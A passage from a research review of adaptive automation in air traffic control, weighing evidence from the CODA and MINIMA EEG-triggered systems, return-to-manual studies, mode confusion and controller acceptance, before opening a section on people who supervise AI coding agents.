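According to the paper's table of the three indices, a high M can support more automation when traffic or task load also indicates demand. The formula omits this condition because it takes the maximum, which lets a high M increase automation by itself. One fix would be to ignore M until S_T or S_L reaches the threshold for Proactive-Light. The next table compares the rules, assuming that the engagement index is rising in the alert controller and falling in the drowsy one.

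| Controller and traffic | Engagement loop | CODA formula | CODA formula with the demand condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, quiet | Automates | Manual | Manual |
| Drowsy, quiet | Returns work | Proactive-Strong | Manual |
| Alert, heavy | Automates | Proactive-Strong | Proactive-Strong |
| Drowsy, heavy | Returns work | Proactive-Strong | Proactive-Strong |

The engagement loop's worst error is in the last row, where it gives more work to a drowsy controller in heavy traffic. The repaired CODA formula avoids both errors. But in quiet traffic it puts drowsy and alert controllers alike in Manual mode, so measuring mental state makes no difference there.

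M combines workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance in one number, which is part of the difficulty. An earlier paper from the project, *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)* by Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, listed underload and overload as separate states. It also said that the mode should counteract the harmful effects of the controller's state, and that the system should always interpret this state in the context of the traffic. By that principle, an underloaded controller should get less automation and an overloaded one more, which a single scale from low to high need can't express.

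CODA's designers propose a decision tree to sort the 729 possible combinations of the six scores, each with three levels, into a few simple rules. A tree can treat "drowsy and quiet" differently from "drowsy and busy". To help adjust the rules, the designers also collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same in a given situation. These judgements show what people think the system should do, which may not be what works.

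More work may help a controller who is drowsy from boredom, but one who has been awake for 20 hours needs to be relieved. Controllers in the CODA workshops suggested that the system alert a supervisor in cases of fatigue or overload, and for an exhausted controller this is probably better than any change of mode.

### Which states predict a poor takeover?

A mental-state trigger is useful only if the state it measures predicts how well people cope when automation fails. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested this with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. Half worked with software that resolved conflicts by itself, and half with software that only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging routes. Both versions missed six of the 30 conflicts, and the students had to find and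 resolve those themselves.

Every three minutes the simulation paused, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The failures occurred about three minutes after a set of ratings, so a real system would have had some time to act on the ratings.

Students resolved fewer of the conflicts the software had missed after their workload or fatigue had risen above their own average. The odds of resolving one fell by a factor of 1.75 for each extra point of workload and 1.40 for each extra point of fatigue. For a student who normally resolved 70% of these conflicts, one more point of workload would mean resolving about 57%, and one more point of fatigue about 63%. Higher trust predicted better results, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.36 per point. The researchers suggest that trust may have risen as students learned to predict when the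 software would fail.

Engagement did not predict takeovers when the two groups were combined. In the group whose software resolved conflicts by itself, students who were more engaged than others responded faster, by about 3.4 seconds per point of self-rated engagement. This is weak support for using engagement as a trigger, although self-ratings may not measure the same thing as an EEG.

The workload result also doesn't fit the theory of underload well, because missed conflicts were associated with higher workload. But the students had about eight aircraft at a time and had to accept and hand off every one, so they may never have been idle enough to be underloaded. The analysis also tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a pattern in which controllers miss more conflicts when workload is either very low or very high.

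These relationships may not be stable. In an earlier experiment by the same group, higher trust predicted slower takeovers, more fatigue sometimes predicted faster ones, and workload made no difference. The new study, with the same number of students in the matching condition, did not reproduce the trust and fatigue results. Effects that change between two samples of students at one university would be a risky basis for a trigger for real controllers.

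The fatigue result suggests that a tired controller is more likely to miss a conflict. But Griffiths and colleagues did not change the automation in response to the ratings, so the result also can't show whether that controller would have done better with more work or with less.

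## Does it keep professional controllers vigilant under high automation?

Returning tasks to controllers probably keeps them more vigilant, at least while they have the extra work, but the evidence comes mostly from brain signals rather than from how well they controlled traffic. In 2017 the European project MINIMA had Italian controllers supervise highly automated traffic in a simulator. When an index based on their brain signals suggested that vigilance was low, the system returned some tasks. By that index, the controllers spent about 39% of the session in low vigilance, compared with 60% when the automation stayed at its highest level. They did not keep aircraft apart any better, though the researchers distrusted that measurement. A later project, CODA, also reported better vigilance in a 2025 trial with only four controllers.

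### Supervising automated arrivals

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) describes the MINIMA experiment. *Evaluation Results* (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account written for the project's funder, gives more detail on the technical problems and includes a performance measure that the later paper leaves out.

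The participants, working controllers with an average age of 45, watched a simulated radar display of flights arriving at and leaving Munich airport. An arrival manager, software that plans the order and paths of landing aircraft, sent speed and descent instructions automatically. The controllers could add their own instructions with a mouse, but the researchers told them to step in only to prevent aircraft from getting too close to each other.

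Each of the two runways had about 30 arrivals and 15 departures an hour, so the airspace was dense. Any underload came from the automation rather than a shortage of aircraft, so returning tasks to controllers should be able to fix it.

Each controller did two 45-minute sessions in random order. In one, the automation stayed at the high level. In the other, the system checked the vigilance index every five minutes, lowering the automation level if the index had been mostly low and raising it again if the index had been mostly high. NASA's engagement loop used the same negative feedback, but MINIMA left at least five minutes between switches, which gave controllers some time to get back into the work.

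The two levels differed in many ways:

| | High automation | Low automation |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft entering the sector | Software accepts them | Controller accepts them |
| Conflict predicted within 60 seconds | Software resolves it | Software highlights the aircraft and the controller acts |
| Aircraft off its path or schedule | Software corrects it | Software highlights it and the controller acts |
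| Aircraft the controller hasn't looked at | No alert | Software highlights it after it has flown 1.5 nautical miles |
| Display of the spacing between landing aircraft | Hidden | Visible |
| System messages | Need no response | Need a response |
| Size of the sector | Standard | Larger |
| Questions about the traffic | None | Appear on the screen |

The low level therefore returned conflict resolution to controllers but gave them extra help, because the software still searched for conflicts. Returning the search to controllers has the best support from earlier studies, but the experiment did not test it.

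It also can't show which of these changes made the difference. Answering a question every few minutes might keep a controller as alert as accepting aircraft does. If so, a designer could leave the automation running and just add the questions.

The larger sector is the most interesting change for a quiet night shift because, unlike returning tasks, it adds aircraft, so it could also help when light traffic causes the boredom. But MINIMA tested it only in dense traffic, and only together with the other changes in the table.

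### How the index learned to recognize vigilance

The index came from 14 electrodes on the scalp. Before the main sessions, each controller watched the high automation for 15 minutes to train an algorithm on that person's brain signals. The researchers told the controller that they might ask about the traffic at any time. They asked one question after three minutes and another after five, then no more, so that the controller would relax.

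The algorithm took the first five minutes as an example of high vigilance and the last five as an example of low vigilance. It then looked for the combination of signals that best separated them:

V = 30-second average of (Σ wᵢ fᵢ + b),

where fᵢ is the strength of the signal in one frequency band at one electrode. The algorithm chose the weights wᵢ and the constant b so that V would be close to 1 in the first five minutes and close to 0 in the last five.

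V therefore measures how closely a controller's brain signals resemble those from the start of the calibration. Controllers were presumably more alert then, but they were also answering questions. They answered questions under the low level of automation too, so V may have risen partly because answering questions has a recognizable effect on the signals. Clicking on aircraft and reading messages might have a similar effect. None of these activities would necessarily make a controller quicker to notice an unexpected conflict.

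A preliminary test with five controllers gives some reason to trust the index. The index distinguished the first five minutes of a 20-minute automated session from the last five with about 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The session included no questions, so the index must respond to something other than answering questions. However, the researchers had also used this session to help choose which signals to include, so 82% is probably too high.

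In the preliminary test, Berberian and colleagues also found an odd pattern. As the session went on, theta activity fell, alpha rose in the upper part of its band, and beta rose at the front of the head. NASA's engagement index, E = β / (α + θ), is based on the assumption that beta falls and theta rises as people lose attention. To use invented figures that follow the pattern in the five controllers, suppose that theta falls from 20% to 15% of the signal, alpha rises from 30% to 32%, and beta rises from 20% to 23%. E would rise from 0.40 to 0.49, so the NASA system would take work away from the controller, while MINIMA would add more. Five people are too few to show which index is right, but evidence for one does not support the other.

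### Higher vigilance scores

The average vigilance score was 0.42 with fixed high automation and 0.51 with adaptive automation (p = .0023). The index indicated low vigilance for about 27 of the 45 minutes in the fixed session and fewer than 18 in the adaptive one (p = .002).

Between the first and last five minutes, the score fell by 49.9% in the fixed session and by 21.4% in the adaptive one. A score of zero stands for the controller's state at the end of the calibration, not for a complete lack of vigilance. Like percentage changes in a Celsius temperature, these percentages depend on where zero is set, so a fall of 49.9% doesn't mean that controllers lost half of their ability to notice things. The researchers did not test the difference in decline statistically, because they had too few participants.

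The two accounts differ on the number of participants. Di Flumeri and colleagues report 14, while Berberian and colleagues analysed 13 of 15 volunteers. They lost one volunteer to repeated software crashes during training and excluded a late substitute who had missed training and ran out of time. With 13 people and a different statistical test, the difference in average score was much less certain (p = .042), but the difference in time spent in low vigilance was still clear (p = .0027).

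The display software also crashed during some of the main sessions, so two recordings of the adaptive session stopped after 31 and 37 minutes, while all the recordings of the fixed session ran for the full 45. Vigilance tended to fall with time, so losing the last minutes of two adaptive sessions makes adaptive automation look slightly better than it was. The missing minutes can't explain the whole difference, but they matter for a result as marginal as p = .042.

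The averages don't show whether the benefit continued after the automation resumed, as it did in the engine-monitoring experiments, because they combine periods when controllers had the extra tasks with periods when they didn't. Berberian and colleagues mention that vigilance also fell during the adaptive session when automation was high, which suggests that any lasting effect was limited. Comparing only the high-automation periods of the adaptive session with the same minutes of the fixed session would have been a better test of a lasting effect.

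If controllers need the extra tasks to stay alert, the automation has to be reduced for a considerable share of the time. Under MINIMA's rule, each five-minute period of mostly low vigilance led to five minutes of low automation. Vigilance was low for 39% of the time, so the automation would have been at the low level for very roughly 17 of the 45 minutes. This is a slightly larger share than the ten minutes in every thirty in the engine-monitoring experiments.

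### Looking sooner, but not controlling better

The researchers also tracked the controllers' eyes and recorded how far apart the aircraft were. These measures are valuable because they don't depend on the index. The table gives averages from Berberian and colleagues. Two aircraft counted as too close if they were within 3 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

| Session | Vigilance according to the index | Seconds until the first look at a new aircraft | Share of time with no aircraft too close |
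|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed high automation | Low | 390 | 89% |
| Fixed high automation | High | 354 | 97% |
| Adaptive automation | Low | 378 | 91% |
| Adaptive automation | High | 249 | 82% |

Controllers looked at new aircraft significantly sooner in the adaptive session (p = .045). Di Flumeri and colleagues give average times of four to five seconds, but these numbers match the earlier account's figures for eye fixations per second, so they are almost certainly mislabelled. Waits of four to six minutes seem long for a professional controller, but perhaps aircraft appeared on the display well before they reached the sector.

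Nearly all of the improvement came in the periods of high vigilance. Many of those periods probably coincided with low automation, when controllers had to accept each new aircraft themselves and the software highlighted any they had ignored. The task and the highlighting may have made them look sooner without making them more alert in general. Such highlighting can be useful, but it replaces part of the controller's monitoring instead of improving it.

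Other eye data from the fixed session are more reassuring. Even when the index was low, controllers kept looking over the whole sector. They also made slightly more fixations per second than in the adaptive session (4.6 against 4.3, p = .034). The researchers interpreted the lower rate in the adaptive session as a sign of more careful looking. But they also described the fixation rate as a measure of general activity, which would mean that controllers monitored more actively in the fixed session. The fixation rate is therefore not much help in deciding which session had better monitoring.

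Controllers were worse at keeping aircraft apart with adaptive automation, and the difference was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = .050). The worst figure, 82%, came from the adaptive session when vigilance was high, which is the state the system was meant to produce.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this finding. Several controllers thought that aircraft were not following their instructions, and some may have stopped giving them. The recordings showed that the simulator carried out the instructions, but the aircraft were already descending continuously, so the effect could be hard to see. The low level of automation also enlarged the sector, which gave the controller more aircraft that could get too close to each other. It also made the controller resolve conflicts that the software would otherwise have handled, so the comparison was partly between controllers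 and software.

The size of the numbers is another reason for caution. A figure of 82% means that aircraft were too close for almost 11 minutes in every hour, which would be a disaster in a real sector. Controllers rarely let this happen at work, so the simulation or the measure must have been very different from their usual job.

Berberian and colleagues suggested leaving out the performance results, and the 2019 paper does. It states that performance could not be measured because the automation left controllers nothing to do. Yet in its conclusion, it calls the controllers "the best-performing" when describing the benefits of adaptive automation, a description the experiment does not support.

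Even with perfect measurements, the experiment could have detected only a huge improvement. The researchers planned one loss of separation in each session for the controller to prevent. For a simple sign test to reach p < .05, at least six of the 13 controllers would have had to prevent it in the adaptive session but not in the fixed one, even if none did the reverse. The researchers kept conflicts rare on purpose, because frequent ones would have kept the controllers awake. Other experiments on vigilance face the same problem, because making failures frequent enough to count also removes the boredom.

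### What the controllers reported

The controllers' average NASA-TLX workload rating rose from 38 to 43 with the extra tasks, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .55). With so few controllers, the true increase could be much larger or zero. A moderate increase would have been acceptable, since the project's goal was to give idle controllers more to do.

The controllers also rated how often their minds had wandered, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The average rating for thoughts unrelated to the task fell from 2.02 to 1.63, and the average for distracting thoughts about the task, such as how well they were doing, fell from 2.28 to 2.00. Neither change was significant. They thought about the traffic and the software's decisions roughly as often in one session as in the other.

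The ratings don't show what the typical controller preferred, although Di Flumeri and colleagues concluded that controllers found the adaptive session less frustrating and easier to do well in. Median frustration fell from 3.8 to 1.0 on a scale that goes up to 33, but the average hardly changed (9.1 to 9.0) because a few people were very frustrated in both sessions. Controllers' median rating of their own performance improved, but their average rating got worse.

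### Would a timetable have worked as well?

MINIMA varied both whether the controller ever got tasks back and whether the timing depended on brain signals. A third session with the same amount of low automation at random times would have separated their effects. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledged this and expected random switching to reduce the decline too, but less effectively, because the tasks would not come back when the controller needed them.

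Earlier evidence makes that expectation doubtful. Bailey and colleagues found little benefit from timing the switches to each student's own brain signals. In MINIMA's fixed session, average vigilance declined for most of the 45 minutes, with a partial recovery around the middle. If most controllers follow a similar pattern, the system could return tasks on a timetable, after about 15 minutes, without measuring anything. Controllers would also not have to wear 15 wet electrodes throughout a shift.

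The 2019 experiment did not compare the algorithm with a timetable, the obvious cheaper alternative. Four of the ten people who wrote the paper worked for BrainSigns, which developed and patented the algorithm, so the company had a commercial interest in that comparison. Three of the four also analysed the EEG data. The paper declares the connection, which is not a reason to dismiss the results.

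A further weakness is that MINIMA used the same index to control the automation and to judge the result. Its system could therefore keep the index high without keeping the controller ready for a failure. Controllers' first looks at new aircraft were meant to confirm the result independently, but the highlighting makes them hard to interpret.

### The same method for busy controllers

Researchers had already tried a similar system for overload. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò and colleagues (2016) used the same learning algorithm to estimate workload instead of vigilance in a realistic air traffic control simulation. Di Flumeri and colleagues, some of whom worked on both experiments, cite it among several studies in which brain signals controlled automation to improve performance and moderate workload.

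Adaptive automation that works when controllers are overloaded may not work when they are underloaded, because the system checks its estimate of a controller's state against the controller's actions, and an idle controller takes almost none.

### CODA's trial with four controllers

According to Bonelli, CODA held its final trial in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. Four controllers talked by radio to people playing the pilots. The full switching rule applies to routine tasks, but the prototype assigned whole flights to the controller or to an AI assistant, and marked the assistant's flights with a yellow circle. As in the full rule, the controller had to approve each transfer at the lower level of autonomy and could reverse it at the higher one.

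The study used three traffic scenarios. Traffic built up gradually in the first, had two sharp peaks with moderate traffic in between in the second, and fell steadily after a busy period in the third. The third scenario was designed to study how controllers recovered. It is the most relevant to returning work in light traffic, because the system should give flights back as the sector empties.

Bonelli reports that vigilance and situation awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and conflicts became less frequent in peak traffic. These results summarize the whole trial, so they don't show whether vigilance improved while traffic was falling. If the gain came mainly from the peaks, it would support helping busy controllers rather than returning tasks to idle ones.

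Four people can't provide much certainty. Even if all four had improved, a sign test that counted each person once would give p = .125. The controllers came from the international controllers' federation, and CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) lists both the federation and BrainSigns as project partners. These controllers may have been more interested in the idea than most of their colleagues.

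The project's descriptions of the workload results differ. CODA reported improvements in workload, stress and fatigue when it announced its final results, but Bonelli reported no significant change in mental workload. He attributed this to the time it takes to learn the system and the need to monitor the assistant's flights. The second reason should apply to any system that divides traffic by flight, because the assistant's aircraft can conflict with the controller's.

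CODA is also better at measuring low vigilance than at predicting it. Bonelli says that the EEG reliably assessed workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance in real time. Predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonably good, but predictions of vigilance and stress were less accurate and changed too little over time. CODA could therefore miss a controller's gradual loss of attention until it had happened. MINIMA avoided this problem because it made no predictions, but its controllers could wait up to five minutes for a response.

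Both projects reported better vigilance, even though MINIMA gave work to controllers whose vigilance was low and CODA's assistant mostly took work away. Both results could be right, because MINIMA's controllers had almost nothing to do for long stretches, while CODA's had busy periods that could have worn them out. Alternatively, controllers may pay more attention when trying out an unfamiliar system that keeps changing what they have to do. In that case, the benefit could disappear after a few weeks of ordinary shifts.

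CODA's falling-traffic scenario could help to decide between these explanations, but it would not represent a quiet night. A controller whose traffic is thinning out after a rush may want a rest, which taking flights back could delay, while one who has watched four aircraft since midnight has already had plenty of rest. To test whether handing work back helps on a quiet night, researchers would need to start with light traffic and keep it light for an hour or more.

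## What does switching cost, and who should control it?

In the early experiments, people who took a task back after ten minutes of automation did it as well as before. They seem to have done worse when control switched every few minutes, and when a long period of automation ended in a simulated breakdown. In air traffic control, the bigger danger is probably that a controller doesn't notice the switch in control and leaves a pair of aircraft unwatched. A system can avoid this by waiting for the controller to accept each hand-back, but a drowsy controller may never respond. Controllers who have reviewed adaptive assistants want advance notice of changes and time to refuse them.

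### Just after the switch

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) expected people to do worse when they resumed a task that software had been doing. They tested 24 non-pilots on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery over four half-hour sessions. In each session, participants did the tracking, engine and fuel tasks by hand for ten minutes, let software do one of the three for ten minutes, and then did all three by hand again. A control group of six never had automation.

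According to Morrison's report, performance after the return to manual control was on average 3.75% better than before the automation, not worse as expected. In a shorter account of the same experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) also reported that some scores differed before and after the automation, but not significantly, and that the control group's scores were similar.

These scores are ten-minute averages, which could hide a short loss. If someone tracked half as well as usual for the first 30 seconds, the average would fall by only 2.5%, too little to detect in groups of six. The 1992 account reports no "sustained" cost, and the experiment can't support a stronger claim. A controller who takes back the search for conflicts also has more to catch up on than someone who resumes tracking with a joystick.

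People may do worse when they take back a task if the automation has run for longer. In a second experiment in the 1992 report, software monitored the engines for 100 minutes, spread over four sessions, and then shut down for the last 20. The software had caught a constant share of malfunctions for half of the 24 participants, while its reliability had changed every ten minutes for the rest. After the shutdown, the constant-reliability group caught more malfunctions than before, but fewer than the other group. The two groups had been equally good at the task by hand, so the difference came from their experience with the automation. But the shutdown imitated a breakdown, and some people may not have realized at first that the software had stopped.

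Frequent switching also seems to harm performance. Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues, in Morrison's report, let people automate the tracking task for two minutes at a time, as often as they liked. In other sessions the computer switched the automation on a schedule copied from another participant's choices, with a warning before each switch. Preliminary results showed a slight loss in performance in both kinds of session, though it was smaller when people chose for themselves. Sessions had three to ten switches in 20 minutes, and performance was worse in those with more. Poor performance may have caused some of the switching, because people who were struggling could have asked for automation more often.

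There is little later evidence on temporary losses because few of the studies in Johnson's review tested people on the manual task afterwards. A better display might reduce any loss. In work on cockpit displays by Ballas, Heitmeyer and Perez, cited in Morrison's report, people returned to manual control more easily when they could act directly on the objects they saw.

A ten-minute hand-back every half hour is much closer to the schedule that did no harm than to the harmful two-minute schedule. A system that reacted to every small change in traffic could switch as often as that one, which is another reason to use separate thresholds and waiting times.

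### A pair of aircraft that nobody is watching

Mode confusion means acting on a mistaken belief about what the automation is doing. In a hypothetical example, software normally marks two aircraft in red when they are eight minutes from a conflict.

At 14:45 only five aircraft remain in the sector, so the system hands the search for conflicts back to the controller. A message appears for five seconds, but the controller is on the phone to a neighbouring sector and misses it. Two of the five aircraft are at the same altitude and will cross in nine minutes. The controller glances at them at 14:47, sees no red mark, and concludes they will pass safely. At 14:52 a separate last-minute alarm sounds, and the controller has to turn one of them immediately.

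This controller was awake, looked at the right aircraft, and understood how the software worked. Until 14:45, a missing red mark meant that the software had checked the pair and found no problem, but after that it meant that nobody had checked. Static automation can't cause this mistake, because with it a missing mark always means the same thing.

Missing a switch is less dangerous when the software takes over the search for conflicts than when it hands the search back. If the controller doesn't notice a takeover, both search, which wastes some effort, but if the controller misses a hand-back, nobody searches. A brief notice may therefore be enough for a takeover, but a hand-back should require the controller to accept it. Controllers already require this acceptance when they transfer flights between sectors. A conflict detector that kept running in the background would give further protection.

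CODA's designers tried to prevent mode confusion by keeping the system simple. Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes because more would be hard to keep track of and two would not distinguish an assistant that suggests from one that acts. Each flight appears as a card in either the controller's or the assistant's column and moves to the other column when responsibility changes. The display always shows the current mode and signals every change. These features address the right problem, but the paper does not test whether they reduce mistakes.

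A busy controller could still overlook a moving card, especially one on a separate screen. The designers used a separate display partly for technical reasons. They would prefer to show the main information on or near the radar display, but warn that mixing the two too closely could make it unclear which information comes from the assistant.

### Should a system reassign work by itself?

Charles Billings and David Woods raised a more general objection to adaptive automation in 1994. A system that changes its own behaviour may be hard for its operator to predict, and could weaken the situation awareness it is supposed to protect.

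Both men had also argued for human-centred automation. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control*, describes this as the principle that the operator must keep final authority and that only the operator may decide how and when to divide the work differently. A practical reason Inagaki gives is that the computer that decides when to switch can fail through faulty hardware, software errors or bad data, so the operator has to monitor its decisions as well as do the original job.

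Rouse gave the main reply in 1988, pointing out that people need help most when they have the least time to ask for it. Someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one. Rouse concluded that the aid would sometimes have to start the switch itself.

Inagaki gives examples in which strict human authority could lead to deaths. One combat aircraft system warns the pilot to pull up to avoid hitting the ground, and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond. When an engine fails during take-off, a pilot has one or two seconds to recognize the failure, decide whether to stop, and begin stopping. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, tried to climb away from a mountain but forgot to retract the speed brakes. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash.

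How much authority to give the computer also depends on the goal. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. On average, the procedure finished soonest when the operator had a limited time to veto the computer's action before it went ahead. The operator's workload was lowest when the computer acted and then informed the operator.

All of these replies concern people who are overloaded or short of time. A controller with five aircraft usually has time to consider whether to take a task back, and returning it two minutes late does little harm. Rouse's argument is therefore a good reason to let software start helping without permission, but not to let it return work without permission.

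The strength of Billings and Woods's objection about predictability depends on what triggers the switch. If the system hands back the search whenever six aircraft remain, the controller can see the change coming. A switch on a timetable is even easier to predict. With a trigger based on brain signals, the controller can't see the measurement that causes the switch, so the objection is much stronger.

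### Who starts the switch?

The system and the controller can share control of a hand-back in several ways, which differ most in what happens when the controller isn't paying attention.

| Arrangement | If the controller isn't paying attention |
|---|---|
| The system switches and then informs the controller | Nobody may be doing the task |
| The system announces a switch, which the controller can refuse | Nobody may be doing the task once the time to refuse runs out |
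| The system offers the task and waits for an answer | The software keeps the task and the controller stays idle |
| The controller asks for the task | The software keeps the task and the controller stays idle |

Only the last arrangement is adaptable automation. The first three are adaptive.

Experiments comparing switching controlled by people with switching controlled by the system have had mixed results. Inagaki cites a 1991 study by Hancock, Arthur and Caird in which people doing several tasks at once managed resources more efficiently when they could choose whether to automate the tracking task. Harris, Goernert and colleagues found in 1994 that leaving the choice to people could be less beneficial when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly.

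These findings are compatible because a person who can see work building up has time to prepare and choose a convenient moment to switch. When work arrives suddenly, choosing becomes one more task. Traffic usually thins out gradually, so a quiet sector is closer to the case where people have time to prepare. However, both studies examined getting help, not taking work back. The experiment in Morrison's report that let some people refuse a hand-back found no clear advantage for any version.

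### Would a drowsy controller ask for work?

Adaptable automation relies on people to recognize what they need, and they may be bad at this when they are tired. Harris, Hancock and Arthur, in Morrison's report, studied people who could automate part of a demanding set of tasks during a 100-minute session. In the first period when automation was available, the people who managed fuel worst used automation most. By the second period, the average fuel error had risen from 522 to 1,178 gallons, but the people with large errors seldom used the automation. The researchers concluded that tired people are less likely to use optional help, even when they need it.

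That experiment was small, and its participants were busy rather than idle. Still, its result is a bad sign for a system that relies on controllers to ask for more work at three in the morning. People who turn on help can at least expect some relief. A controller who asks for the conflict search back trades an easy job for a harder one, and the benefit, being readier for a failure, is hard to notice.

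Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues suggested the opposite arrangement, in which the computer controls switching when workload is high and the person controls it when workload is low. They reasoned that people's own reports reveal that they have too little to do sooner than their performance does. For example, a controller may feel bored long before missing anything.

Both views could be right at different times. Early in a quiet period, a bored controller may notice the boredom and ask for work, but an hour later may be too drowsy to think of asking. If so, a system that waits for a request works best before the problem becomes serious.

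As a compromise, controllers could choose the rule in advance. At the start of a shift, a controller could set the system to offer to return the conflict search whenever the sector has held six or fewer aircraft for ten minutes. The software would keep searching until the controller accepted. If the controller didn't answer within a minute, the system could alert a supervisor, since a controller who ignores a clear message in a quiet sector may need a break. The controller would keep the authority that Billings and Woods wanted to protect, but would make part of the decision early, while still alert.

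None of the experiments covered here tested such a rule. Its weakness is that controllers could refuse every offer, which would leave the automation static. A provider would then have to decide whether to make some manual work compulsory, as training already is.

### What controllers say they will accept

According to a 2000 publication from EUROCONTROL, the European organization for air traffic management, controllers are very selective about automated help. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson cite it in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*. More recent studies show how this selectiveness applies to particular tasks.

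Marsman and colleagues interviewed three former controllers for CODA. The controllers emphasized that no two traffic situations are the same and that an assistant must not interfere with a controller's plan. They also thought that some stress improves a controller's work, so a system should not react to every sign of it. They warned that a stream of notifications could disrupt the controller's picture of the traffic.

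The 14 strategies from this work include keeping automation at a standard level most of the time, changing modes rarely, and limiting how much work the assistant takes over so that the controller can take everything back if it fails. The designers assumed for the time being that controllers could not override the system, but the version Veyrié and colleagues describe lets them refuse or reclaim tasks.

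The second group of views comes from three workshops in Toulouse with several students and eight instructors, each with more than 15 years' experience. The prototype gave controllers five seconds to stop the assistant from taking a task. The two instructors who reviewed the final version thought this was much too short. They suggested 10 or 15 seconds, and wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started it.

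Besides advance notice of mode changes, the instructors wanted a symbol on the radar screen next to anything the assistant had changed, and only brief warnings about their own mental state. They did not want to lose time checking the assistant's work. They also recommended moderate use of the assistant so that controllers keep their skills, which directly supports handing tasks back.

The workshops also showed why a fixed list of tasks to share may not work. A change of speed may be a routine way to smooth the flow of traffic, or it may keep two aircraft apart. Even a routine instruction can be part of a larger plan, as when a controller delays it to keep options open. Software that detects only an unfinished task might take it over at the wrong moment.

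Controllers in Sweden made a similar distinction. In *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025), two of them tried an assistant in a simulator and then discussed it with other participants. The group thought it could usefully coordinate flights near the border between two sectors, but objected to letting it resolve conflicts for one particular flight, because the pilot of any other aircraft might ask for a new route and the controllers didn't know how the assistant would react.

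The controllers also worried about losing their skills if the assistant handled most situations and handed back some of the difficult ones. Hand-backs in light traffic should usually give them easier practice, but a quiet sector can still contain a difficult conflict. A system should avoid handing back the search for conflicts just as a difficult one develops, when the controller has the least time to catch up.

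The group then designed a task they were willing to delegate. A flight from Norway to Poland may have to wait up to 30 minutes before it can turn onto a direct route that avoids a restricted area. The assistant would watch for that moment and notify the controller, who would need about ten seconds to check the new route for conflicts. The controllers trusted the assistant to check for restricted areas, but not for conflicts.

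This division of work is sensible because software handles the long wait and the controller judges the traffic. It is also consistent with the argument for returning the conflict search to controllers. But it removes a reason for the controller to keep looking at that flight, so it could add to underload on a quiet night.

These opinions come from a few people who were mostly reviewing systems that take work away. They are good evidence of what makes an assistant irritating or confusing, but much weaker evidence of whether a controller on a night shift would accept extra work from a machine that could do it itself.

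### What is already in use

Control already moves between people and software on airline flights. In Inagaki's example, pilots usually steer by hand during take-off, let automation manage the vertical path during the climb, and often leave all navigation to it during cruise. They may take back some control for the descent. Pilots make these changes themselves, so this is adaptable automation. The collision-avoidance system for combat aircraft is adaptive, but it helps in an emergency and doesn't return work to an idle pilot.

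None of the systems described here returns tasks to controllers in response to light traffic in everyday service. MINIMA tested the idea in a simulator, and CODA's interface is a research prototype. CODA's rule returns the system to Manual mode when demand falls, but this gives the controller only routine tasks.

A 2019 EUROCONTROL position paper listed unanswered questions, including how to disengage automation, how users can foresee what it will do next, and how to prevent skill loss. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved performance, but that there was limited research on recovery from failures and few guidelines for designers. They also listed a need for systems in real operation.

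Air traffic control planners have also favoured permanently automating the search for conflicts, the task that would be most useful to return to controllers. A National Research Council committee concluded that software should do most of the collection and analysis of information, while controllers made most of the decisions. Searching for conflicts is a form of analysis, so under this plan it would stay with the software.

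The way providers introduce new automation could also work against returning tasks to controllers in light traffic. A quiet sector is a natural place to try new automation, because the controller has time to recover if it fails. Veyrié and colleagues recommend starting at low intensity, although the instructors also wanted to see the assistant work well during five to ten minutes of significant traffic. A provider that began in quiet sectors would be automating most when traffic was lightest.

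When traffic thins out, a control centre supervisor can already give a controller more to do by merging two neighbouring sectors and putting that controller in charge of both. If each sector has four aircraft, each controller has six pairs to compare. After the merger, one controller has eight aircraft and 28 pairs, although the aircraft in many of those pairs will be too far apart to matter.

Merging sectors gives a controller more aircraft, as MINIMA's larger sector did. This adds every kind of work, including talking to pilots. It also avoids the kind of mode confusion in the example, because it doesn't change what the software does.

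Merging sectors also creates work at each switch, because the controller has to learn the traffic in the second sector, and someone has to take that sector over again when traffic builds up. Centres merge sectors mainly to match staffing to traffic, not to keep controllers alert. Even after a centre has merged all the sectors it can, the remaining controller may have only a few aircraft, and any additional work then has to come from tasks the software is doing.

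## What can be learned for people who supervise AI agents?

People who supervise AI agents miss many errors, and the aviation research suggests that doing some of the work themselves might help them catch more. Searches found no experiment that gave a task back to an agent's supervisor and then measured how well they checked the agent's later work. The closest studies found that people spot more errors in code they wrote themselves, but perhaps only because they knew that code well. The comparison with air traffic control is also imperfect, partly because a supervisor can have a lot to check even when no agent is asking for anything.

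### The job in 2026

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing a program. Most research on supervising agents concerns coding agents. The supervisor describes a task, approves or refuses some of the agent's actions, and checks the result. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of experienced developers, analyses this job with a framework that Thomas Sheridan developed for people supervising machines. Sheridan also devised the ten-step automation scale.

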